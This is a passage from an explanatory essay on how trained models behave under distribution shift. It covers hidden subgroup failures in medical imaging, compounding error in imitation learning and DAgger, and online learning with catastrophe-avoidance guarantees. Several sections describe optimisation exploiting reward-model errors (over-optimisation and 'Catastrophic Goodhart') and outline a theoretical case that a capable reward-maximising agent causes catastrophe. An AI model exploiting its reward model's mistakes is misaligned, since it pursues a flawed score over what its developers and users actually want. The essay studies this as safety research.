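The same pattern appeared in models closer to practical use. Ten copies of a model for diagnosing diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test, although only 287 images came from the new camera. Another experiment compared 100 versions of a system that scores how similar two sentences are, built on the early language model BERT. All 100 agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. But they differed in how closely their associations of professions with women matched the real share of women in those professions, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7.

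Those models are all old now. More recent work on language models finds that they disagree most where data is scarce. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models came to agree faster and more reliably on frequent tokens than on infrequent ones. Larger models diverged and then converged again late in training, while smaller ones never converged again, so scale may well reduce the problem. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new training runs to study such differences and found some outliers, but its largest model has only 410 million parameters. Repeating the experiment fifty times with a frontier model would be extremely expensive.

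### Failures hidden within a good score

Sometimes the held-out cases already contain the weakness, and a change in the mix of cases only makes it matter more. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. They measured its performance by *AUC*, the probability that the model ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

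The model's overall AUC for detecting collapsed lungs was 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed the errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on treated patients. But a collapsed lung is usually harmless once treated and can be fatal if it isn't. If a hospital used the model to find only untreated patients, their share of the positive cases would rise only fivefold, from 20% to 100%, yet every positive case would then come from the group on which the model performs worst.

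Training helped to create this fault, because a drain is a good clue that the lung has collapsed, and a model that uses drains as a clue gets a lower loss. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such cases from underspecification, because when a misleading clue lowers the loss, training favours its use in every well-trained copy of the model, and changing the random seed won't help.

A model's weakness can go unnoticed because the cases are rare and subtle, even when no misleading clue is involved. A hip-fracture model found 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones, a small sample. By those figures, subtle fractures made up 6% of the total and nearly a third of the misses. Poor performance on a subgroup is not always dangerous. A third model did poorly on degenerative joint disease, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this was unlikely to matter clinically.

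Developers can measure such a group once they know it exists. To find unknown groups, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried sorting cases automatically by the model's internal representation of them. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On the dataset with joint disease, the method separated almost nothing.

The problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that methods for protecting the worst-performing group generally need to know the groups, but clinically important failures do not always match the information hospitals record. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammography models, found that the models were more likely to miss abnormalities when there was architectural distortion, where tissue looks pulled out of shape. This held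 after adjustment for breast density, race and age. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with misses, so an audit by those two categories would not have found the weakness.

### Accuracy on the line

However, there is strong evidence that shifts do not usually break what training has taught. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on cases from its training distribution and on cases from a different one. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other, on axes stretched to allow for accuracy's limits of 0 and 100%, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The two accuracies should have had little relation if shifts usually undid training.

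*R²* measures how closely points follow a line, and 1 is a perfect fit. For 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected set of similar images, *R²* was 0.996. For 162 models that classify satellite images, tested on images from later years, it was 0.984. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as neural networks in several of these tests. Training for longer or on more data moved a model up the line without changing the line.

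This result supports the selection argument more than the bounds do. The bounds permit almost any result after a large shift, but in these experiments models that did better on the old cases reliably did better on the new ones too. The result is also compatible with underspecification, because Miller and colleagues compared models across a wide range of accuracies, while D'Amour and colleagues compared copies whose accuracies differed by about a tenth of a percentage point. An overall trend can predict very little across such a small difference.

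But the lines only describe which models do better, so accuracy could drop substantially for every model and still follow the line. Miller and colleagues also report exceptions. In a dataset of tumour images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

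### When better scores predict worse results

The correlation between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy after a shift can even be negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the correct label. In one version, they also corrupted the labels with probability one half. Among models that fitted these corrupted labels perfectly, higher accuracy on the training distribution went with lower accuracy after the shift. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and weaker but still positive for models that did not fully fit the corrupted ones.

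Sanyal and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. To fit a wrong label, a model has to use features that are irrelevant to the real task. This may cause few errors on familiar cases, but when the shift changes those features, they can outweigh the relevant ones and turn correct answers into wrong ones. They prove that, for linear classifiers, the probability of a wrong answer grows with the number of irrelevant features the model uses, provided the shift moves those features in a direction that favours the wrong answer and the model's original margin is small. In simulations with noisy labels, more data raised accuracy on the old distribution and lowered it on the new one, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise.

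A training loss of zero was therefore part of the problem in these experiments. But corrupting labels with a probability of one half is extreme, and the reversal needed both the noise and the misleading clue. The experiments prove that higher accuracy on cases like the training ones can go with lower accuracy on different cases, but they don't show that this is common.

It is hard to judge from the usual benchmarks how often it does so. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many of these benchmarks show a positive correlation because they leave out harmful shifts in misleading clues. If so, the regularity that Miller and colleagues found is real but less informative about the shifts that matter most.

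### Why the averages say little about the tail

Even an almost perfect correlation between models' average accuracy on the original and shifted tests barely limits rare errors, because a small group of cases has little effect on either average. On a shifted test of 10,000 cases, getting all ten cases in a group wrong instead of right lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. For a model with 90% accuracy, that is a third of the test's standard error. Two models can therefore both fit the correlation even if one is always right about the group and the other is always wrong.

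Models that perform better on average can also do worse on larger groups of cases, and the average does not show it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called OODSelect to search shifted test sets for subsets of cases that models with higher ordinary accuracy tend to get wrong. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports the team's finding that the best model on average in the old setting could be the worst for 6 to 75% of the data in a new one. For example, some chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity.

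The model with the best overall accuracy can be the worst for most patients. In an invented example, one model gets 80% right on three-quarters of the patients, where a rival gets 82%, and 98% on the rest, where the rival gets 88%. Its overall accuracy is 84.5% against the rival's 83.5%. It is worse for most patients by only two percentage points, so "worst" need not mean disastrous. A search for bad subsets also tends to find some by chance, so it matters that Salaudeen and colleagues found subsets with a recognisable common meaning. The researchers also separated out the cases that models most often got wrong, to avoid mistaking plain difficulty for a misleading clue.

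*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for predicting a model's accuracy in a new setting before developers have any correct answers from it. It finds that these methods fail when the mix of subgroups changes and a strong misleading clue defines the subgroups, a situation that resembles the chest drain case. In a further test without such clues, five methods ranked accuracies fairly well, with average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 across categories.

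### Does large-scale pretraining solve the problem?

Modern models train on so much data that fewer of the cases they meet in use are really new. A broader training distribution lowers many of the ratios in the change-of-measure bound and leaves fewer of them infinite. It also makes good results harder to interpret. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* points out that web-scale datasets may contain the image styles that a test treats as new. A high score on such a test could reflect familiarity with those styles as easily as an ability to handle unfamiliar ones. The paper builds large training sets without those styles to find out how image models perform when they haven't seen them.

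In recent tests on unfamiliar data, the performance of pretrained models fell by very different amounts. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared such models on three real datasets. Performance fell most when models for childhood lead exposure were tested on a different socioeconomic group, and least when models for voting were tested on a different region. The average drops were small. When the models were grouped by type of pretraining data, the group with the largest mean drop lost about 0.019 of AUC, and some others improved slightly on certain datasets. Drops were larger on EarthShift, a satellite-image benchmark described in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026). All eight models lost roughly 15 to 20% when tested on new places, sensors or periods, and pretraining on satellite images made them no more robust than pretraining on ordinary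 photographs.

None of these tests involves the largest language models. All of them report averages, so the small drops are reassuring only about typical performance after a shift.

A drop in a model's confidence on unfamiliar cases could at least warn its users. *Beyond Accuracy* tested models on artificially degraded satellite images and found that good calibration on clean images was a poor predictor of calibration on degraded ones. Models pretrained on satellite images had larger calibration errors than the other models at every type and severity of degradation, and they were consistently overconfident.

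## What happens when a model's own choices lead it to unusual cases?

In all of those examples, something outside the model changed the mix of cases. When a model acts on the world, its outputs affect which cases it gets next, so it can leave its training distribution without any outside change.

Suppose the chemical company lets the engineering assistant adjust a plant's valves. The developers train it on logs of skilled operators, and the loss measures how well it predicts the operator's adjustment in each situation. This method is *behaviour cloning*, the simplest kind of *imitation learning*. Skilled operators keep the pressure within a narrow range, so the logs contain almost no cases of high pressure. If the assistant opens one valve too far, the pressure rises, and the assistant must then act in a situation that the logs barely cover. The change-of-measure bound may allow any error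 rate there, and a second mistake can push the pressure higher still. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

### How one mistake can cost a whole run

The cost of compounding error can grow with the square of the length of a run, as Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed. Take a run of *T* decisions in which each step costs at most 1. Let ε be the average probability, over the *T* steps, that the learner's action differs from the expert's in the states that the expert reaches. Developers can estimate this error rate from held-out logs. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the argument has three steps:

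1. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a state that the expert reaches.
2. The probability that a run contains a first mistake is therefore at most the sum of the error probabilities at each step, which is ε*T*.
3. After that mistake there is no guarantee, and the run can lose at most *T* steps in total.

Multiplying the last two quantities gives

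extra cost of the learner over the expert ≤ ε*T*².

If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the worst case is about half of this, because the first mistake happens halfway through the run on average.

Now suppose ε is 0.001 and *T* is 1,000. The assistant matches the operators 99.9% of the time on the logs, so it makes an average of one mistake per run in the states they visit. But ε*T*² is 1,000, which is as many steps as a run can fail, so the bound rules out nothing. If mistakes are independent and equally likely at each step, 63% of runs contain at least one. With the same score on the logs, an assistant that never recovers from a mistake loses an average of about 368 steps per run, while one that recovers immediately loses an average of one. If runs last only 100 steps, the assistant that never recovers loses about 5.

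The quadratic growth does occur in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. The previous item is always correct in training, but in use it is the model's own output. By his formula, an error rate of 0.001 in training can lead to about 284 wrong outputs in a sequence of 1,000.

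### Training on the learner's own states

How much a mistake costs depends largely on whether anyone could still put it right. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of a run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues start from a run that the expert controls throughout, and hand its steps to the learner one at a time. Each handover adds at most *u*, and only if the learner's action differs from the expert's. So if the learner's error rate is ε *on the states that the learner itself reaches*,

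extra cost ≤ *u* × *T* × ε.

With *u* = 5 and the earlier numbers, that is 5 steps per run instead of up to 1,000. The difficulty is that nobody knows which states the learner will reach until it has been trained. The method that Ross and colleagues propose, *DAgger* (short for Dataset Aggregation), deals with this by alternating between acting and training:

1. Record the expert, and train a first learner on the recordings.
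2. Let the learner act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states, and add the answers to the dataset.
4. Train a new learner on the whole dataset and go back to step 2. At the end, keep the learner that performs best in validation.

If the assistant lets the pressure climb in the second step, the operators supply the missing examples of what to do at high pressure in the third. With enough data in each round, and a number of rounds roughly proportional to *u* × *T*, at least one of the learners has an extra cost of at most *u* × *T* × ε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate of the best single candidate on all the states collected. The guarantee is therefore useful only if some candidate can handle both ordinary and unusual states.

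DAgger also needs an expert who can label any state the learner reaches, and its guarantee depends on whether the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, *u* is as large as *T* and the guarantee is no better than the quadratic one. The guarantee is therefore weakest for catastrophic errors, such as a burst tank, from which no operator can recover. The learner must also reach bad states during training to get labels for them. That did no harm in Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros., the video games where Ross and colleagues tested DAgger, but training for a chemical plant would need a good simulator.

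### When plain imitation is enough

The quadratic bound gave researchers a reason to prefer interactive methods such as DAgger. But an average error rate per step does not determine how the mistakes are spread across runs. An error rate ε of 0.001 over 1,000 steps could mean one mistake in nearly every run, or a thousand mistakes in one run out of a thousand. In the second case, 99.9% of runs are perfect, and the average loss per run is at most one step's worth.

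In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) count the runs in which the learner departs from the expert at any point. If the expert is deterministic, a departure is equally likely whether the learner or the expert is in control, because the two runs are identical up to the first difference. So a low rate of departures on the expert's runs means an equally low rate on the learner's runs, regardless of their length.

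The log loss turns out to control this quantity. It adds up over steps as it does over tokens, so minimising it fits the distribution of entire runs. With *n* recorded runs and *N* candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, the guarantee is that with probability at least 1 − δ

extra cost ≤ 8*R* × ln(2*N*/δ) / *n*,

where *R* is the largest total reward a run can earn. The length of the run does not appear. With a million candidates, 10,000 recorded runs and 99% confidence, the extra cost is at most about 1.5% of *R*.

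The error can still depend on length through *R* or *N*. If every step can earn a reward of 1, *R* equals *T* and the error grows in proportion to length, which is still much better than quadratic growth. If the learner has a separate rule for each step, ln *N* also grows with *T*. A transformer avoids this because it uses the same parameters at every step. Experts who act partly at random are harder to imitate, because the error then shrinks only with the square root of *n*, and the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the length.

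In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer runs did not make the imitator worse. Results for text generation were similar but less clear. This is good evidence that errors don't have to compound. But the guarantee covers average reward, and an extra average loss of 1.5% of *R* could mean that about one run in 65 loses all its reward.

The assumption that the expert's policy is among the candidates also matters. It fails if the operators respond to the sound of a pump and the assistant has no microphone, or if the model is too small to represent what the experts do. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that compounding error can then return. With any training objective that adds up separate losses for each token, the learner's error over whole sequences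 can exceed that of the best available candidate by a factor that grows in proportion to sequence length. The data contains enough information to avoid this, but the known method for extracting it requires too much computation to be practical.

### Small errors in continuous actions

Counting mistakes works for tokens or chess moves, where an action either matches the expert's or doesn't. But a valve can take any position between open and closed, and a learner will almost never match the operator's setting exactly. By the earlier definition, the learner makes a mistake at every step, however small the difference, and the guarantees above become useless.

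What matters instead is whether small differences grow. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that they can grow exponentially even in systems that seem very safe. In their examples, a disturbance dies away quickly if nobody acts, and also if the expert is in control. Yet any method that learns only from recordings, and produces a smooth and deterministic policy, has an error in use of at least about

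1.05^*T* × the achievable error on the expert's states

on some system in the family, up to constants and a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^*T* is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot tell apart from the recordings. Each has its own expert, whose corrections stabilise that system but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either expert. A learner that does imitate must adopt some pattern of corrections, and on one of the two systems its small errors compound. In a simulation of a hard case, behaviour cloning built up large errors, and over time even random actions did better than the learned policies, because the effects of the random actions died away.

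Several methods can limit this error. Robot developers often have a policy choose several actions at once and carry them out before the next observation (*action chunking*), or generate actions with a diffusion model, which can produce more complicated randomness. Both reduced the error in the simulations. Ordinary behaviour cloning is also enough if the expert's recordings are varied enough to show how to correct small deviations. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system itself is unstable, no method using recordings alone can avoid exponential growth of the error in the worst case. These results are about specially constructed systems. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, but it did no worse on longer runs.

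### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

A model trained to imitate reaches unusual cases by accident, but training a model to maximise a learned score pushes it towards them, because some of the highest scores are mistakes. Developers of language models commonly train a *reward model* on human comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. They then use its score as the reward in further training, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

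The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the assistant gives a certain dangerous answer once in a million tries, and the reward model wrongly scores it above all others. Sampling with *n* = 1,000 would then return that answer about once in a thousand uses, even though the mistake hardly affects the reward model's average error.

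Even random errors make the score misleading when it is used to select answers. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Then, on average, half of any gain in the score is error. The reward model may be right on average over all answers, but it overrates the ones selected for high scores. True quality still rises with the score in this simple model. It would fall only under further conditions, such as larger errors for bad answers.

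Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such a fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on its preferences, then optimised a language model against them. They measured how far the language model had moved by its *KL divergence* from the original, which is the average of ln(new probability / original probability) over the new model's outputs. Best-of-1,000 sampling gives a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats.

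With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

*d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. At first the gold reward rises, but past a certain point more optimisation lowers it, even as the learned score keeps improving. This is *over-optimisation*. The formula for best-of-*n* was a real prediction, since Gao and colleagues chose it using values of *n* up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000.

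Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimisation about equally well, which gives the selection argument some support. A lower loss therefore seems to help, but past some point further optimisation still does harm. Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted those methods too, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality.

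### Why a penalty for moving away can fail

Developers usually try to prevent over-optimisation by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the model's KL divergence from the original model. They hope that a model close to the original will mostly produce answers that the reward model scores accurately. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early in their experiments. It did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

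*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) argues that whether the penalty can work at all depends on the largest errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, like the bell curve.

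Suppose a developer wants to increase the average reward by 10. One way is to raise the total probability of outputs with rewards above some high threshold *t* to 10/*t*. The next table gives the KL divergence this requires if the original probability of exceeding *t* is 1/*t*³ (heavy-tailed) or *e*^(−*t*) (light-tailed).

| Threshold *t* | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
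|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

With the heavy tail, higher thresholds give the same gain in score with almost no KL divergence from the original model. The new model behaves like the original nearly all the time, but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous score. If such scores come from errors in the reward model, true quality does not improve at all. A penalty on KL divergence cannot prevent this, because the divergence is close to zero. With a light tail, a small divergence allows only a small gain. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

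Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails. Starling's scores for answers from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, while its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring strings but found none worth exploiting. Producing the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 and would require more than 13 nats.

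This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered very few of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. Light tails are not enough on their own, either. The gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and Kwa and colleagues think this was likely because errors were not independent of quality. They also expect some future rewards to be heavy-tailed, as financial returns are. Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but a trading system would then be penalized no more for a huge loss than for a large one, which is a serious drawback when the aim is to prevent catastrophic errors.

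### How much optimisation the data can support

More recent measurements suggest that extra data raises the safe limit only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (*M*). For each reward model, they found the *n* at which best-of-*n* sampling gave the highest gold reward. This *n* rose roughly linearly with √(log *M*), with an *R*² between 0.97 and 0.99 when the labels had no noise. A fit to log *M* was nearly as good, so the exact form is uncertain, but fits to *M* and √*M* were much worse.

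In the theory behind the formula, *M* comparisons give information about at most 2*M* different answers, so a developer can do no better than pick the best of those. The expected maximum of 2*M* draws from a bell curve grows only as √(log *M*). If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log *M*), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by about 40%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted KL divergence should grow only with log *M*, since going further risks over-optimisation. They measured average gold reward, though, not the worst answers that optimisation produces.

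So far, there are only theoretical results on how bad those answers could become. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that maximises a fixed reward based only on outcomes, where the reward imperfectly captures what its designers want. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount would avoid catastrophe and still let it do useful work.

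The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Marklund and colleagues assume that the agent finds the best possible policy for its reward, that maximising an arbitrary reward would destroy almost everything of value, and that random or simple behaviour is safe. Their example of the last assumption is a coding agent for an energy grid, which would need considerable skill to get a harmful change accepted. That assumption is plausible where other people check the work, but not for an assistant that directly controls a plant's valves, where random settings could burst a tank.

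## Does feedback from the environment remove the errors that training left?

Most of the guarantees so far apply to a model whose parameters stay fixed after release. But developers can keep training a model on the cases it meets in use. If the engineering assistant gives a wrong pressure limit for the unusual alloy, an engineer may notice and report it. The developers then add the right answer to the training data, and the next version no longer makes the mistake. Gaps in the original training data would then hardly matter, because use would supply the missing cases.

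### When no single decision matters

Paul Christiano gives a careful version of this argument in *low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain. When the mix of cases changes, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining on the new cases eventually corrects it. The system does little total harm in the meantime because each decision matters little. Developers therefore don't have to anticipate difficult cases.

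Christiano also states this as a formula. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the expected outcome, assuming the system behaves as its developers want from then on. Let *k* be the number of decisions the system makes before training can take account of a given one. Over *T* decisions, the goal is a total outcome within about

ρ × *k* × √*T*

of what an ideal system would achieve. The average shortfall per decision then tends to zero, because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*. The quantity ρ*k* is the damage that the system could do before retraining catches up with it, and the goal is only meaningful if this is small compared with everything at stake.

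For *k* = 1, the argument uses the same step-by-step handover as the analysis of DAgger, with an ideal system in place of the expert. The total shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls from each handover, so it stays low if training keeps that sum low on the cases that arise.

Christiano acknowledges that gradient descent is proven to keep such a sum within about √*T* only when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys to get stuck in), and a neural network's loss is not convex. He expects a similar result to hold in practice, at least compared with the best model that training can find. Some feedback also takes years to arrive. A "low-stakes" setting can still be harmful, and he describes a world that deteriorates through thousands of small changes that nobody understands.

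The argument is convincing for most of the assistant's billion requests. A customer who gets the wrong paint colour complains, and the next version does better. But ten of the requests are dangerous, so if the billion are spread over a year, a dangerous one arrives about every five weeks. Even if the developers retrain the assistant every month, they may learn about each hazard only after a tank bursts, and the next dangerous request may concern a different hazard.

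### What a regret bound allows

The mathematical theory of learning from feedback is called *online learning*. In its standard form, a learner has *N* experts to choose from, and in each round it picks one at random with probabilities of its own choosing. It then finds out how much each expert would have lost in that round, between 0 and 1. Its *regret* is its total expected loss minus the total loss of the best single expert. (An "expert" can be any fixed rule, such as one version of the assistant.)

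A simple way to keep regret low is the *exponential-weights* method, also called *Hedge*. Every expert starts with a weight of 1, and the learner picks experts in proportion to their weights. After each round, as *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (2023) sets out, the learner multiplies each expert's weight by *e*^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number. The standard argument for why this works has three steps:

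1. The total weight starts at *N*. At the end, it is at least the weight of the best expert, *e*^(−η × best expert's total loss).
2. Each round multiplies the total weight by at most *e*^(−η × learner's expected loss + η²/8).
3. Combining these over *T* rounds and taking logarithms gives η × regret ≤ ln *N* + *T*η²/8.

With the best choice of η, this becomes

regret ≤ √(*T* ln *N* / 2).

The bound comes from a 2006 textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi. It doesn't require the rounds to resemble each other or the training cases, so it still holds under distribution shift, which invalidated the earlier guarantees. It holds even if an opponent chooses the losses to make the learner fail.

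With 1,000 experts and a million rounds, the bound is about 1,860 units of loss. That is less than 0.002 per round, which is negligible if one unit is a wrong paint colour. But if one unit is a burst tank, the bound allows about 1,860 more burst tanks than the best expert would have caused.

Assigning a larger loss to catastrophes does not reduce this number. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the theorem for losses between 0 and *L*. With the best η for that range, the bound is *L* times as large. If each burst tank has a loss of 1,000, the learner's regret can be about 1.86 million, which is again enough for 1,860 burst tanks.

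A learner can do much better if one of the experts is never wrong. It can follow the majority of the experts that have made no mistake so far, and each time that majority is wrong, it rules out at least half of those remaining. With 1,000 experts, this can happen at most nine times, however many rounds there are. But the learner may have to make up to nine mistakes to find the perfect expert, so even this guarantee doesn't help where the first mistake is fatal.

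### When chances of survival multiply

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) changes the learner's objective. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The learner tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. This product can be very small even when the average payoff is high. If the payoff is 0.9999 in every round, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 100,000 rounds is about 1 in 22,000.

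The learner never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It can ask a mentor to show it what to do in the current situation. As the number of rounds grows, Plaut and colleagues want the learner's *total* chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks for help to approach zero.

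In general, no learner can achieve both. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and advice about one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, as in their construction when risk changes with the input at a rate of 1. A learner that asks 1,000 questions can cover at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the others, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000. The mentor would certainly have survived. As the number of rounds grows, any learner that asks in a vanishing share of them becomes almost sure to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

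Both aims can be met if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is learnable in the ordinary online setting. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the inputs are not too concentrated. The algorithm runs a version of Hedge over the policies in the class and updates the weights only when it queries the mentor. It also queries whenever the mentor has never recommended its chosen action for a similar enough input.

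Hedge keeps the number of wrong actions low, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the risk from each wrong action. For example, if the learner departs from the mentor's policy 100 times and each departure adds at most a one-in-a-million risk, the total added risk is at most 1 in 10,000.

The limit on each mistake depends on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call *local generalisation*. If the mentor recommends an action for one input, then taking that action for a second input is at most *L* × (distance between the inputs) worse than taking the mentor's action for the second input. They show that without some such assumption, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even for a learnable class. The learner also does no better than its mentor, so an engineer who is wrong about the alloy will pass the mistake on to the learner.

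### Environments with no way back

Many real tasks require a learner to do useful work as well as survive, in a world that its actions permanently change. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a choice they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A learner that knows nothing about the two actions cannot safely try either, because it can never reverse its choice.

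Some definitions of regret hide this problem because they compare the learner with a better policy only in the situations the learner reaches. In Hell, every action is equally bad, so a learner that goes there counts as having done as well as possible from then on. Plaut and colleagues instead start the learner and the mentor in the same place and let each follow its own path. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the learner doesn't, the regret is *T* − 1, which is nearly the maximum.

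Plaut and colleagues prove that, with a mentor, local generalisation and a learnable class of policies, both the average regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor a question can still fall to zero. The proof uses the result about avoiding catastrophe. If a learner's total added risk is at most *c* for every risk that satisfies the assumptions, it loses at most (*T* + 1) × *c* in reward. So if the added risk shrinks towards zero fast enough, the average loss does too. They believe this is the first such guarantee for environments with infinitely many states and irreversible actions.

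The guarantee requires a great many questions. The limit on their number grows roughly as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), where *T* is the number of rounds and *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 32,000 questions in a million rounds for one dimension, 530,000 for ten and 930,000 for a hundred. A learner in a complicated environment might therefore ask in nearly every round for a very long time. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting from a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions, which is encouraging for a pretrained assistant.

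The assumption about distance is harder to satisfy. Suppose the alloy differs from a common steel by 1% in composition but fails at half the pressure. If the learner measures distance by composition, it will treat the alloy as familiar and won't request help. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar example, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. They reply that a good description would not count spots on either side of that threshold as similar. That is true, but someone has to build a detector that recognises the difference, and they acknowledge that their algorithm needs a perfect one. Existing models fall well short. For example, the satellite-image models in an earlier section were overconfident on degraded images.

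The model also leaves out near misses. A person who survives serious food poisoning may be more careful afterwards, even without a mentor. If a hazard gives a warning, such as a pressure alarm that sounds before the tank bursts, an assistant could learn from it in the same way.

### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

Cohen and colleagues instead study whether disasters that would be very unlikely with a human in charge remain unlikely with their Bayesian imitator in charge. The imitator asks its demonstrator for help when it is unsure. It has to act without restarts, whereas Cohen and colleagues point out that earlier theory dealt with environments that restart, like a driving system that gets a new car after every crash.

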